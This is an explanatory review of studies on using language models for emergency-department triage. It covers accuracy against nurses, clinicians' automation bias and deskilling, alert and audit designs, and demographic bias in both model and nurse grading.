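A language model can rate the same patient differently each time because its words are normally chosen with some randomness. Developers can turn most of that randomness off, though small differences may remain. Nurses are inconsistent too, so the model's inconsistency should be compared with how often two nurses would disagree about the same patient, or how often one nurse would rate the patient differently on another day. But a nurse who runs the software twice and gets level 2 and then level 3 learns only that the case is borderline, and still has to choose between them.

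### Guidelines and past cases

In the most favourable of the 2026 studies, the model could look things up. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, connected DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, to Hong Kong's triage guidelines and to 3,000 past visits at one of the city's hospitals. For each new patient, the system works through five steps:

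1. It summarises the nurse's triage note.
2. It picks up to two relevant sections of the guidelines, giving preference to life-threatening conditions and abnormal vital signs.
3. It predicts which specialty will treat the patient.
4. It finds similar past patients in the same age group and specialty.
5. It proposes separate grades based on the patient's clinical risk, the guidelines and the past cases, then settles on one and explains why.

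Wong and Wong tested it on 236 real visits from 2023. Two nurses with more than ten years of emergency experience regraded each visit from the triage information alone, and a third settled their disagreements. DeepSeek-V3 matched the agreed grade 54% of the time without the extra material and 80% of the time with it. The weighted kappa rose from 0.80 to 0.90, about the same as the 0.89 between the two expert nurses.

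The improvement came mostly from fewer false alarms. When the researchers grouped the five levels into three bands, the extra material reduced the share of patients the model over-triaged from 29% to 13%. But the full system did slightly worse with the 46 most urgent patients, putting 43 of them in the top band, while the plain model had put all 46 there.

#### A harm score of 13.7 against 19.5

The researchers also checked the grades against what later happened to 226 of the patients, which let them compare the results with those of the nurses who had originally done the triage. They gave two penalty points for putting a patient who needed substantial treatment or a hospital bed in the slow queue (levels 4 and 5), and one for giving a patient with a minor illness level 3 or a more urgent level. Putting a critically ill patient in the slow queue would have counted for five points, but this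 never happened.

| | Patients needing treatment in the slow queue | Minor cases graded too high | Points | Points per 100 patients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nurses | 13 | 18 | 44 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 8 | 30 | 46 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with guidelines and cases | 6 | 19 | 31 | 13.7 |

The full system put seven fewer patients who needed treatment into the slow queue than the nurses did, but raised one more false alarm. It would score better than the nurses under any points system that counted a missed patient as more than one-seventh of a false alarm, and hardly anyone would set the value that low.

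But the difference in the overall score could easily be due to chance. The system scored better than the nurses on 14 patients, worse on eight and the same on 204. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time. The fall from 13 to six patients in the slow queue is stronger evidence of a real difference, because a result at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time under the same assumption.

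The study provides very little evidence about the most dangerous errors because only 13 of its 226 patients were critically ill. Neither the nurses nor the software put any of the 13 in the slow queue, but a system that missed one such patient in 20 would still have about an even chance of missing none of the 13.

The nurses also worked under harder conditions, grading patients in a busy department while the software took about a minute per case with no queue. The software used notes those same nurses had written, so it benefited from their decisions about what to ask and record. If a nurse didn't ask about chest pain, the software had no information about it.

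Wong and Wong suggest using the system to check nurses' triage decisions, not to replace nurses. It would read each note in the background, stay silent when its grade matches the nurse's, and alert a senior nurse when its grade indicates that a patient may be under-triaged. The senior nurse could only confirm or raise the original grade. They want to run the system silently first and then test it at several hospitals.

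### Newer models

All the models named in these studies are now old. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and even the replication's models date from March 2026 or earlier. There seems to be no published triage test of any model released since mid-2026, so these scores probably underestimate what the best current models can do.

How much they underestimate it is harder to judge, because progress has been uneven. On 70 published diagnostic puzzles, the early version of o1 found the exact diagnosis or one very close to it 89% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, its median score was 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4. But it was not significantly better than GPT-4 at listing the diagnoses that doctors must not miss.

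A stronger model also can't use information that nobody typed in, and Brodeur and colleagues note that their test used only text. Cameras and microphones at the triage desk might eventually supply some of what a nurse sees and hears, but none of these studies tested them.

A hospital can test current models itself instead of waiting for a published study. Wong and Wong ran their whole test from a desktop computer, using a commercial service and 236 old triage notes. With the same method and a few hundred of its own notes, a hospital could compare the latest models with its nurses and repeat the test after each update. It would need several thousand notes to learn how often a model misses a critically ill patient.

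## Whether clinicians catch the tool's mistakes

Moderate supporters of AI triage and the professional bodies that want limits on it both rely on clinicians to notice when the software is wrong. In the invented example, clinicians caught 70% of the software's dangerous errors. If they had caught only 55%, the tool would have had no advantage over nurses alone.

The main threat to this safeguard is automation bias, or deferring to the machine when one shouldn't. Suppose a nurse would have graded a man with chest pain level 2, but enters level 3 because the software recommends it. Psychologists call this an error of commission, because the nurse acted on wrong advice. An error of omission occurs if the nurse looks no further at a woman with early sepsis because the software gave no warning.

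People can also trust software too little. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites a 2015 finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even when it outperforms human judgement. A nurse who saw the software miss a stroke last week may ignore its correct warning tonight. Nurses need to be able to tell the software's good advice from its bad advice, because telling them to trust it more, or less, only replaces one problem with the other.

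### Doctors who received wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran the trial closest to current tools, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group used the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

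Physicians who received error-free advice on all six cases scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice on three of them scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. Newer models make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o, but clinicians may not catch a larger share of the remaining ones, because a tool that is nearly always right gives them less reason to check.

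An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, shows how far a good record can mislead people. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

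| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group scored below 55%, the point at which the tool in the invented example stops being useful. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

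Some cases mislead both the doctor and the software, so agreement with a wrong suggestion isn't always automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from September 2026, physicians reached the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). When they couldn't see the AI's suggestion, they still reached that diagnosis 40.4% of the time, and the difference could be due to chance. A triage nurse is similarly unlikely to catch an error he or she would have made without the tool.

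Older evidence from real patients is more encouraging. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated ECG readings that wrongly diagnosed an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians caught the error in about three-quarters of cases, but they could check the reading against the recording itself. A triage nurse has nothing equivalent to check a grade against, because the grade is partly a forecast.

### Do explanations help?

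Regulators and developers have hoped that clinicians would spot bad advice more easily if they could see the reasons for it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 clinicians in 13 US states, who judged why patients had acute respiratory failure. Some AI predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from deliberately biased models. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one biased model that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

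Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. The small benefit from the heatmaps could be due to chance. Some heatmaps highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density, yet clinicians still followed the predictions.

These figures also give a rough idea of how much bad advice a useful tool can contain. If *p* is the share of predictions that are biased, the gains and losses without heatmaps balance when:

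2.9 × (1 − *p*) = 11.3 × *p*

This gives a *p* of about 0.20, so advice like this would improve overall accuracy if fewer than about one in five predictions were biased, even though clinicians were poor at spotting the biased ones. That calculation counts all errors equally, which a triage nurse can't do.

A language model's explanations are written in fluent sentences, which are easier to follow than a heatmap and may be more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. The nearest evidence comes from education. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, written reasoning made people more likely to accept correct AI advice but less likely to reject incorrect advice.

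The usefulness of an explanation in triage probably depends on whether the nurse can check it. If the software cites an oxygen saturation of 90%, the nurse can look at the monitor. But a well-written argument that someone's chest pain is probably muscular may only make a wrong grade more convincing.

### A few minutes per patient

The physicians in Qazi's trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. According to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, a 2026 interview study in China, triage nurses there have three to five minutes for the whole assessment. They spend much of that time gathering information that the physicians in the trial already had.

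In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affected 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Both times, they worked under time pressure on half of the images. They abandoned a previously correct estimate because of wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other specialties found rates of 6% to 11%.

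Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. In triage, a larger error might mean assigning a level 2 patient to level 4 instead of level 3. The AI still improved the experts' performance overall and offset some of the harm from working quickly. Both good and bad advice may therefore affect a nurse's accuracy more when the nurse is hurried. However, the study was small, and estimating a percentage from an image is very different from assessing a patient.

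The number of false alerts matters too. In the earlier example of a risk model, only 160 of 1,140 alerts were correct. A nurse who dismissed all of them without looking would be right 86% of the time, so experience with the tool would seem to justify ignoring it.

### Sound advice that nobody uses

Emanuel and colleagues' argument for autonomous AI relies on a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which GPT-4 alone did much better than physicians who used it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians with access gained almost nothing from a tool that could have improved their answers a great deal.

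Two trials in working clinics and hospitals also suggest that clinicians don't simply adopt what a language model writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not, and found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This counts against automation bias, but it means that the chatbot's good advice had no visible effect on those decisions either. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (August 2026) found that staff in an emergency department used a new tool less and less over four weeks, although its introduction was safe.

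### Doctors who improved on bad advice

The best evidence that clinicians can overcome poor advice comes from Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Their AI recommends how much fluid and blood pressure-raising medication to give a patient with sepsis. On past records, its recommendations were better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but no better, and possibly worse, in complex cases. The researchers gave 228 critical care physicians six complex cases, with AI advice on all but one.

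A panel of experts had rated the possible treatments in advance. Physicians who saw a single treatment recommended by the AI made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time. Always following the recommendation would have led to an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time. Physicians without AI made an optimal choice 47.1% of the time, though the difference between the two groups of physicians could be due to chance.

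Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation chose that exact treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians who couldn't see it, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good advice. But when the advice was poor, many chose a slightly different dose of fluid or medication, which was often a better treatment. A few wrote that the AI had made them think harder, and one felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

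This kind of adjustment may work less well in triage. If a nurse thinks a patient is level 2 and the software recommends level 4, the natural compromise is level 3. A compromise between two doses may be the best treatment, but a patient with a possible heart attack who was graded level 3 would stay in the waiting room.

None of these experiments involved triage nurses. No published experiment from 2026 or earlier seems to have given triage nurses deliberately wrong AI grades. The Yale nurses who often agreed with TriageGO did better than the tool did alone, but that study couldn't show how they would have graded the same patients without the tool.

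### The Mount Sinai comparison

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of triage nurses with a model. In September and October 2024, 574 nurses in New York's Mount Sinai system recorded at the end of triage whether they expected each patient to be admitted. Over 46,912 visits, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%.

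Accuracy is a poor measure here because most patients go home. Someone who predicted that nobody would be admitted would have been right 80.6% of the time, only one percentage point less often than the nurses. The share of admitted patients identified is a more meaningful measure, and the model's was six percentage points higher than the nurses'.

The researchers combined the two by counting the nurse's answer as a vote alongside the model's. The combination was 86.2% accurate, while the model alone was 86.7% accurate at the same cut-off. That cut-off is stricter than the one used for the 85.4% figure. It made the model alone the most accurate version, but the model then identified only 45.3% of admitted patients, far fewer than the nurses did.

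The study didn't test whether human review helps. The nurses made their predictions without seeing the model's, so they had no chance to catch its errors or learn from it. The model also used the nurse's triage notes and the ESI level the nurse had assigned, which was one of its strongest predictors. Much of the nurse's judgement was therefore already in the model, so adding the same nurse's prediction made little difference.

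A yes-or-no vote also discards how sure the nurse was. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cameron and colleagues in which a scoring tool predicted admission better than nurses overall, but nurses did better when they were confident. Cameron's team suggested using the tool's prediction unless the nurse was certain it was wrong.

The Mount Sinai result is good evidence that a person's opinion doesn't always improve a model's prediction. But the result is about predicting admission, so it is much weaker evidence about judging urgency.

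### Losing the skill to check

The mammogram and pathology experiments both suggest that experience gives clinicians some protection against bad advice. If regular use of AI weakens their skills, they will become worse at catching its mistakes, even if they catch them well when a hospital first installs the software.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

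That is a large drop for experienced doctors in so short a time, which is one reason to treat the finding with caution. The study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. It also doesn't show whether the decline would continue, or whether the doctors would recover their skill after a while without AI.

The loss of skill could be smaller or larger in triage than in colonoscopy. Nurses still have to question patients and take vital signs, so they would keep practising part of the skill. But a new nurse who has always seen the software's grade first may never learn to grade without it. Nobody seems to have measured this loss in triage nurses. A hospital could do so by having nurses work some shifts without the tool and comparing their accuracy over time. Those shifts would also give nurses practice for when the computers fail.

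### Grading first, then seeing the advice

One proposed remedy is to hide the software's grade until the nurse has entered their own. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a 2026 set of face-matching experiments, cites preliminary evidence that people who decide first are less likely to follow wrong AI advice. It calls for further studies in other fields to confirm this.

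Medical studies have used this order without establishing that it helps. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a July 2026 study, emergency doctors and others judged each chest X-ray before seeing the AI's marks on it. Since everyone followed that order, the study can't show whether seeing the AI first would have been worse. The pathology experts also made their own estimates two weeks in advance, and the AI's estimate still influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own did.

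Sivaraman and colleagues expected physicians to reason more independently if the AI listed several options to consider or to avoid, instead of recommending one. In their experiment, physicians who saw options to consider made an optimal choice 47.9% of the time, and those who saw options to avoid did so 42.9% of the time. Neither format was better than having no AI, and listing options to avoid was significantly worse than giving a single recommendation.

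Grading first also has a drawback. If the software has found a prescription for warfarin, the nurse should know before deciding what to ask. A hospital could show such facts from the record immediately and hold back only the recommended grade.

### Alerts only when the software disagrees

Wong and Wong propose that the software stay silent unless it suspects under-triage. Suppose nurses dangerously under-triage 100 of 10,000 patients, and the software objects to 60 of those grades and wrongly objects to 3% of the other 9,900. Staff would see 357 alerts instead of 10,000 recommendations, or about one for every 28 patients, and 17% of the alerts would be correct. (These numbers are invented.)

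This prevents most errors of commission, because the software can't prompt a nurse to choose a less urgent grade. But the other 40 patients produce no alert, and a nurse who knows the software is checking may take the lack of an alert as a sign that the grade is right. The software may also miss what the nurse missed, because it uses the nurse's notes. Wong and Wong tested their system only on past records, so they have no evidence yet on how nurses would respond to the alerts.

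### Auditing agreement as well as overrides

Hospitals can also review the cases in which a nurse overruled the software. This can reveal that nurses are ignoring good advice, but it can't detect automation bias, because it leaves out the cases in which a nurse accepted a wrong grade. An audit therefore has to include a random sample of cases in which the nurse agreed with the software.

An audit can reveal more if nurses grade first, because the record then contains the nurse's first grade, the software's grade and the final one. Rosbach and colleagues describe a measure called the weight of advice:

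weight of advice = (final grade − first grade) ÷ (software's grade − first grade)

The weight a nurse gives the software's advice is how far the nurse moves toward it, as a fraction of the gap between their initial ratings. If a nurse starts at level 4, the software recommends level 2 and the nurse settles on level 3, the weight is 0.5. It is 0 if the nurse ignores the advice and 1 if the nurse adopts it fully. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, and in one study GPs who assessed cancer risk with AI gave its advice a weight of about 0.54. The average alone doesn't show whether a nurse catches the software's mistakes, because the weight should be close to 1 when the software is right and close to 0 when it is wrong. A hospital therefore needs patient outcomes or expert review to determine which recommendations were right.

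How managers use the results will affect how nurses behave. The Shanghai survey, *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, links nurses' willingness to use AI triage to psychological safety, the sense that they can speak up without punishment. If managers question every override but never question nurses who agree with the software, nurses can most easily avoid trouble by accepting whatever it recommends.

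## Which patients the errors fall on

An average error rate doesn't show which patients a tool's mistakes affect. Suppose half of a department's patients are women and its software under-triages 3% of all patients. That could mean 3% of each sex, or 2% of men and 4% of women.

### Where unequal errors come from

A model trained to predict a nurse's grade learns whatever patterns past grades contain. If nurses tended to rate women with chest pain one level less urgent than men with the same symptoms, a model that accurately predicted their grades would do the same. Russon, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed studies that found biases in emergency department data, and warned that AI tools built on such data may perpetuate them.

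Developers can train a model on outcomes instead, but outcomes also depend on people's decisions. For example, a patient reaches intensive care only if a doctor sends them there. A well-known care-management algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs because it used past spending as a measure of illness.

Some groups also appear rarely in the records. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) drew on 407,428 visits to a Boston emergency department, only 4.4% of them by Asian patients. If a hospital trained a model on 10,000 such visits, about 440 would be by Asian patients. If 2% of those patients were critically ill, the model would have about nine critically ill Asian patients to learn from.

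Finally, a neutral detail can act as a proxy for group membership. Zhang found that White patients in Boston were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients with the same acuity level. The model in that study, gpt-4o-mini, treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity, so software like this could favour White patients even without data on their race.

### Changing one detail

In a counterfactual test, researchers write two versions of a case that differ in one detail, such as the patient's sex, and count how often the grade differs. This is more informative than comparing the average grades of men and women, because men and women arrive with different illnesses. Suppose the grade differs in 12 of 100 pairs, with the woman graded less urgent in eight and the man in four. The rate of changed grades is 12%, the ratio is 2 to 1 against women, and the net disadvantage to women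 is four percentage points.

Young and Matthews tested five language models this way on 9,346 pairs. They took the complaint, vital signs and medicines from real Boston records, invented a first name, and changed the name and sex in the second version of each pair. They then repeated the test with two attempted fixes, telling the model to ignore demographics in one and removing the patient's name, age and sex in the other.

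| Model | Grades changed | With fairness instruction | With name, age and sex removed | Ratio against women, no fix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

A ratio above 1 means the model more often gave the less urgent grade to the woman. DeepSeek and Gemini did this, while Nemotron gave the less urgent grade slightly more often to the man. The ratios for GPT and Mistral could be due to chance.

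Much of the apparent sensitivity to sex in how often Nemotron, Mistral and DeepSeek changed their grades may be inconsistency. Removing the name, age and sex should have made the two texts in each pair identical, yet Nemotron still graded 63.5% of the pairs differently. But inconsistency should hurt men and women about equally, so it can't explain DeepSeek's ratio of 2.15. Removing the name, age and sex lowered that ratio to 1.00, but removing only the name and sex left it at 1.25.

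DeepSeek's bias was strongest for chest pain, where 91 changes went against women and 10 against men. Gemini's ratio was nearly 5 to 1. Bias is dangerous here because a patient having a heart attack depends on someone taking the pain seriously.

All five models also used level 1 too rarely. Young and Matthews had chosen their cases so that every level was well represented, and nurses had put 16.8% of the patients in level 1. Gemini put only 1.6% there, and moved most of the nurses' other level 1 patients to level 2. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced every model's agreement with nurses, and Gemini then put 93% of patients in level 1. Benning and colleagues got their best result by leading a model through the grading decision, so the effect seems to depend on how the steps are written. Gemini's large swing could also come from a technical fault, such as software misreading the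 longer answers.

#### Young women with headaches

Newer models can show a much larger difference on a single case. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, described a patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, and changed only the age and sex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the young man to the emergency room 96.7% of the time, but the young woman 6.7% of the time. The figures were 66.7% and 6.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 23.3% and 0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The difference disappeared when the patient was 65.

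The models tended to diagnose the young women with a pressure disorder that is most common in women of childbearing age, and advised an ordinary appointment. For men, they kept a brain tumour or similar growth among the possibilities. A patient's sex is a legitimate clue to the diagnosis, but being female doesn't rule out a tumour. The test also repeated a single case many times, so it is weak evidence of how often such differences occur. The age pattern was the opposite in *EQUITRIAGE*, where Gemini's bias against women was greatest among patients over 65.

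### When the label changes the queue

A changed grade shows that a model is inconsistent, but not which grade was right. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study by Jarrett and colleagues that judged models' choices by what later happened to the patients. Using records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, they paired patients who seemed equally ill on arrival, though only one of them later deteriorated. Three open-source language models had to choose which patient in each pair to prioritise. With neutral clinical information alone, all three picked the right patient well above chance.

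The researchers then added a detail to the summary of the patient who would deteriorate. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that they ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department worsened every model's choices at both hospitals. In the worst case, it turned the model's choice away from the sicker patient in 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%.

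Wording also mattered. The researchers compared "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with "17 visits in the past 12 months", and "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The stigmatising version always did more harm, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Both versions added a detail, so the summary's extra length alone can't explain the gap.

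Within each pair, the facts differ as well as the tone. Someone who injected heroin today faces dangers that someone on stable treatment may not, so tone alone doesn't explain the lower priority the models assigned. But those dangers are a reason to see the patient sooner, which makes the lower priority harder to defend.

The result complicates one of the best arguments for AI triage, which is that software can search the medical record for history the nurse doesn't have. That search could also turn up the label that leads a language model to move the patient down the queue, so a hospital can't assume that more information will improve the triage grade.

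Race, language and insurance had no consistent harmful effect in Jarrett's study, but the models only chose between two patients at a time, and the results varied a lot from model to model. Neither race nor sex had a detectable effect in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

A racial difference did appear when language models worked in teams. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang, Wang and Yang with 20 teams that discussed each case before deciding how urgent it was. The versions of a case differed only by the word "Black" in the patient's description. In 57 of 60 runs, the teams rated the Black version as more urgent, and in the other three there was no difference. This would help Black patients but make everyone behind them in the queue wait longer. A hospital also has to test the whole team, because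 each model could pass when tested alone.

### Insurance, housing and other details

Zhang added 32 kinds of background detail, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version, to 220 patient records. For about three-quarters of the 32, the model's grades showed a statistically significant difference between the two versions, when chance alone would produce one or two such differences. Some details moved the grade in the same direction whether they were favourable or unfavourable.

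But some of the details were relevant. In one unfavourable version, the patient had left hospital within the past two weeks, and in another, travel had greatly delayed the patient's arrival. A nurse would want to know both, so the three-quarters figure reflects reasonable caution as well as bias.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 352 real children's visits, adding one detail at a time. It dropped one model that gave different answers to the same case. The instructions told the models to ignore race, language, insurance, housing and similar details.

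The models often changed their grades. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest, did so in 40.8% of cases, and a version of MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, did so in 41.2%. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller general model, changed its grade in 16.0% of cases, but this fell to 5.3% after the researchers trained it further on triage cases.

Part of this is a reaction to any extra text. Merely stating that a family spoke English changed 19.0% of the original Qwen model's grades. Comparing two versions of a detail is more revealing:

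| Detail added | Grade became less urgent | Grade became more urgent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | not given in the text | 15.6% |

With unstable housing, 18.2% of grades changed, with about 15.6% becoming more urgent and 2.6% less urgent. The original model therefore tended to give more urgent grades to patients whose families lacked English or a stable home, so it wasn't consistently biased against disadvantaged patients. Active substance use was an exception, making the grade less urgent in 19.9% of cases.

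After the further training, Qwen still responded to details added to a case. When the researchers added that a child was having a seizure, the retrained model made the grade more urgent every time, compared with 85.8% of the time before. But when they added that the child had arrived during a busy night or weekend, it made the grade less urgent in 10.5% of cases, although a busy department doesn't make a child less ill.

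### Bias in nurses' grades

Nurses' errors are unequal too. Brooks (2024), in *Triage*, reports that Black patients in the Californian study by Sax and colleagues had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients, and a 4.6% higher relative risk of over-triage. If nurses under-triaged 3.3% of White patients, they would have under-triaged about 3.9% of Black patients, or six more per 1,000. Both errors were more common among Black patients, so nurses seem to have graded them less accurately, not just less urgently.

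Such comparisons can't fully separate bias from differences in illness, and nobody can observe how a nurse would have graded the same patient if the patient's sex were different. For *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025), Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues trained a language model to imitate the grades recorded by nurses at a Bordeaux hospital, then swapped the patient's sex in 72,444 records. The female version of a record was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get the less urgent grade. With American records, the difference was 2.2 points.

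The American records came from the same Boston hospital as those in *EQUITRIAGE*, so the results can be roughly compared. By the same net measure, Gemini disadvantaged women by about 1.7 points and DeepSeek by about 4.4. Gemini was therefore about as biased as the imitation of human triage, and DeepSeek about twice as biased. The two studies sampled patients differently, so small gaps between these figures mean little.

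The Bordeaux method also has a weakness. When the researchers changed the patient's sex in the written notes but not in the separate sex field, the model's grades became more urgent on balance by 10 to 12 points, whichever way they swapped it. The model reacted far more to the edited or contradictory record than to the patient's sex. Guerra-Adames and colleagues present their result as a source of hypotheses about how nurses behave, not as proof.

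### Can hospitals correct a biased model?

An article in ACEP Now (2023) argues that most of the risk of bias comes from data that people created, and that the methods behind AI can expose and then reduce this bias. Before a model triages any patients, a hospital can run thousands of paired cases through it, make changes and run the cases again, which it can't do with its nursing staff.

Some corrections work. Removing the patient's name, age and sex nearly eliminated the changes in Gemini's grades and barely reduced its agreement with nurses. In Bordeaux, retraining the model without any mention of sex closed the gap between men and women. But telling GPT and Mistral to be fair made their grades much less stable, so a hospital has to test each correction on the model it plans to use.

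Software that ignores age can also do harm by missing some of the danger to older patients, since Nguyen found that patients aged 80 and over were at much higher risk than younger adults with the same grade. Including age may not be enough, though. Halıcı, Cesur and Çelik (2026), in *Subgroup Differences in Agreement Between an Algorithm Guided Large Language Model*, compared ChatGPT 5.2 with triage staff on 1,960 visits to a Turkish hospital. The model had each patient's age and illnesses, but cases where it chose non-urgent and staff chose urgent were still more common among older patients and those with diabetes or injuries. The researchers didn't check what happened to the patients, so the staff may have been wrong in some of these cases.

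Children present a similar problem. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, a language model had to pick the sicker of two children. It was right nearly 90% of the time when an infant was sicker than an adolescent, but only about half the time when the adolescent was sicker. Ashour and El-Banna's review found little evidence on children, and its fairness figures were projections rather than observed results.

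A hospital can also miss bias by running only one kind of check. Among patients DeepSeek gave the same grade, nearly equal shares of men and women went on to need admission, so the model looked fair by that measure. But changing the patient's sex in the case description showed a clear bias against women. Hospitals need both checks, because a model that treats identical cases the same way can still underestimate the risk to a group whose illness looks different.

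The main objection to the argument for correction is that software repeats its bias at scale. If a model with DeepSeek's net bias graded a million women a year, about 44,000 of them would get a less urgent grade than they would have as men. But human bias also operates at scale, and the figure for nurses would be 22,000 at the 2.2 points that Guerra-Adames and colleagues estimated from the Boston records. The objection is therefore strongest against a model that is more biased than the nurses or that nobody tests.

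Having a nurse approve each grade gives little protection if the nurse and the software share a bias. A nurse who already doubts a frequent visitor is unlikely to object when the software recommends level 4. If the hospital later trains a new model on the grades nurses approved, the new model will learn the same mistake. Jarrett and colleagues recommend that, before a triage model influences anyone's care, it be checked against what happened to a hospital's past patients and tested to see whether labels such as a psychiatric history change its recommendations.

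## Whether scheduling and supply tools are safer

The advice to start with scheduling and supplies is based on the assumption that mistakes there rarely hurt patients. That is plausible for some administrative tools, but others affect how long patients wait, whether they get a bed, and how many patients each nurse looks after.

### What hospitals already use

Most US hospitals with predictive AI already use it for clinical work. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) provides the latest federal figures, from a survey that ran from April to September 2024. The first two columns of the table cover only hospitals with predictive AI. The third is a rough estimate of the share of all hospitals, based on the 71% that had predictive AI in 2024.

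| Use | 2023 | 2024 | All hospitals, 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Predicting inpatients' risks | 92% | 92% | 65% |
| Finding high-risk outpatients | 78% | 87% | 62% |
| Scheduling | 51% | 67% | 48% |
| Billing | 36% | 61% | 43% |
| Recommending treatments | 43% | 45% | 32% |

AI use grew fastest in billing and scheduling, but clinical risk prediction is still more common. Many hospitals therefore seem to have done the opposite of the advice. Predicting which inpatients will deteriorate is different from triage, but it isn't low-stakes. The survey gives no figures for staffing, bed planning or supplies.

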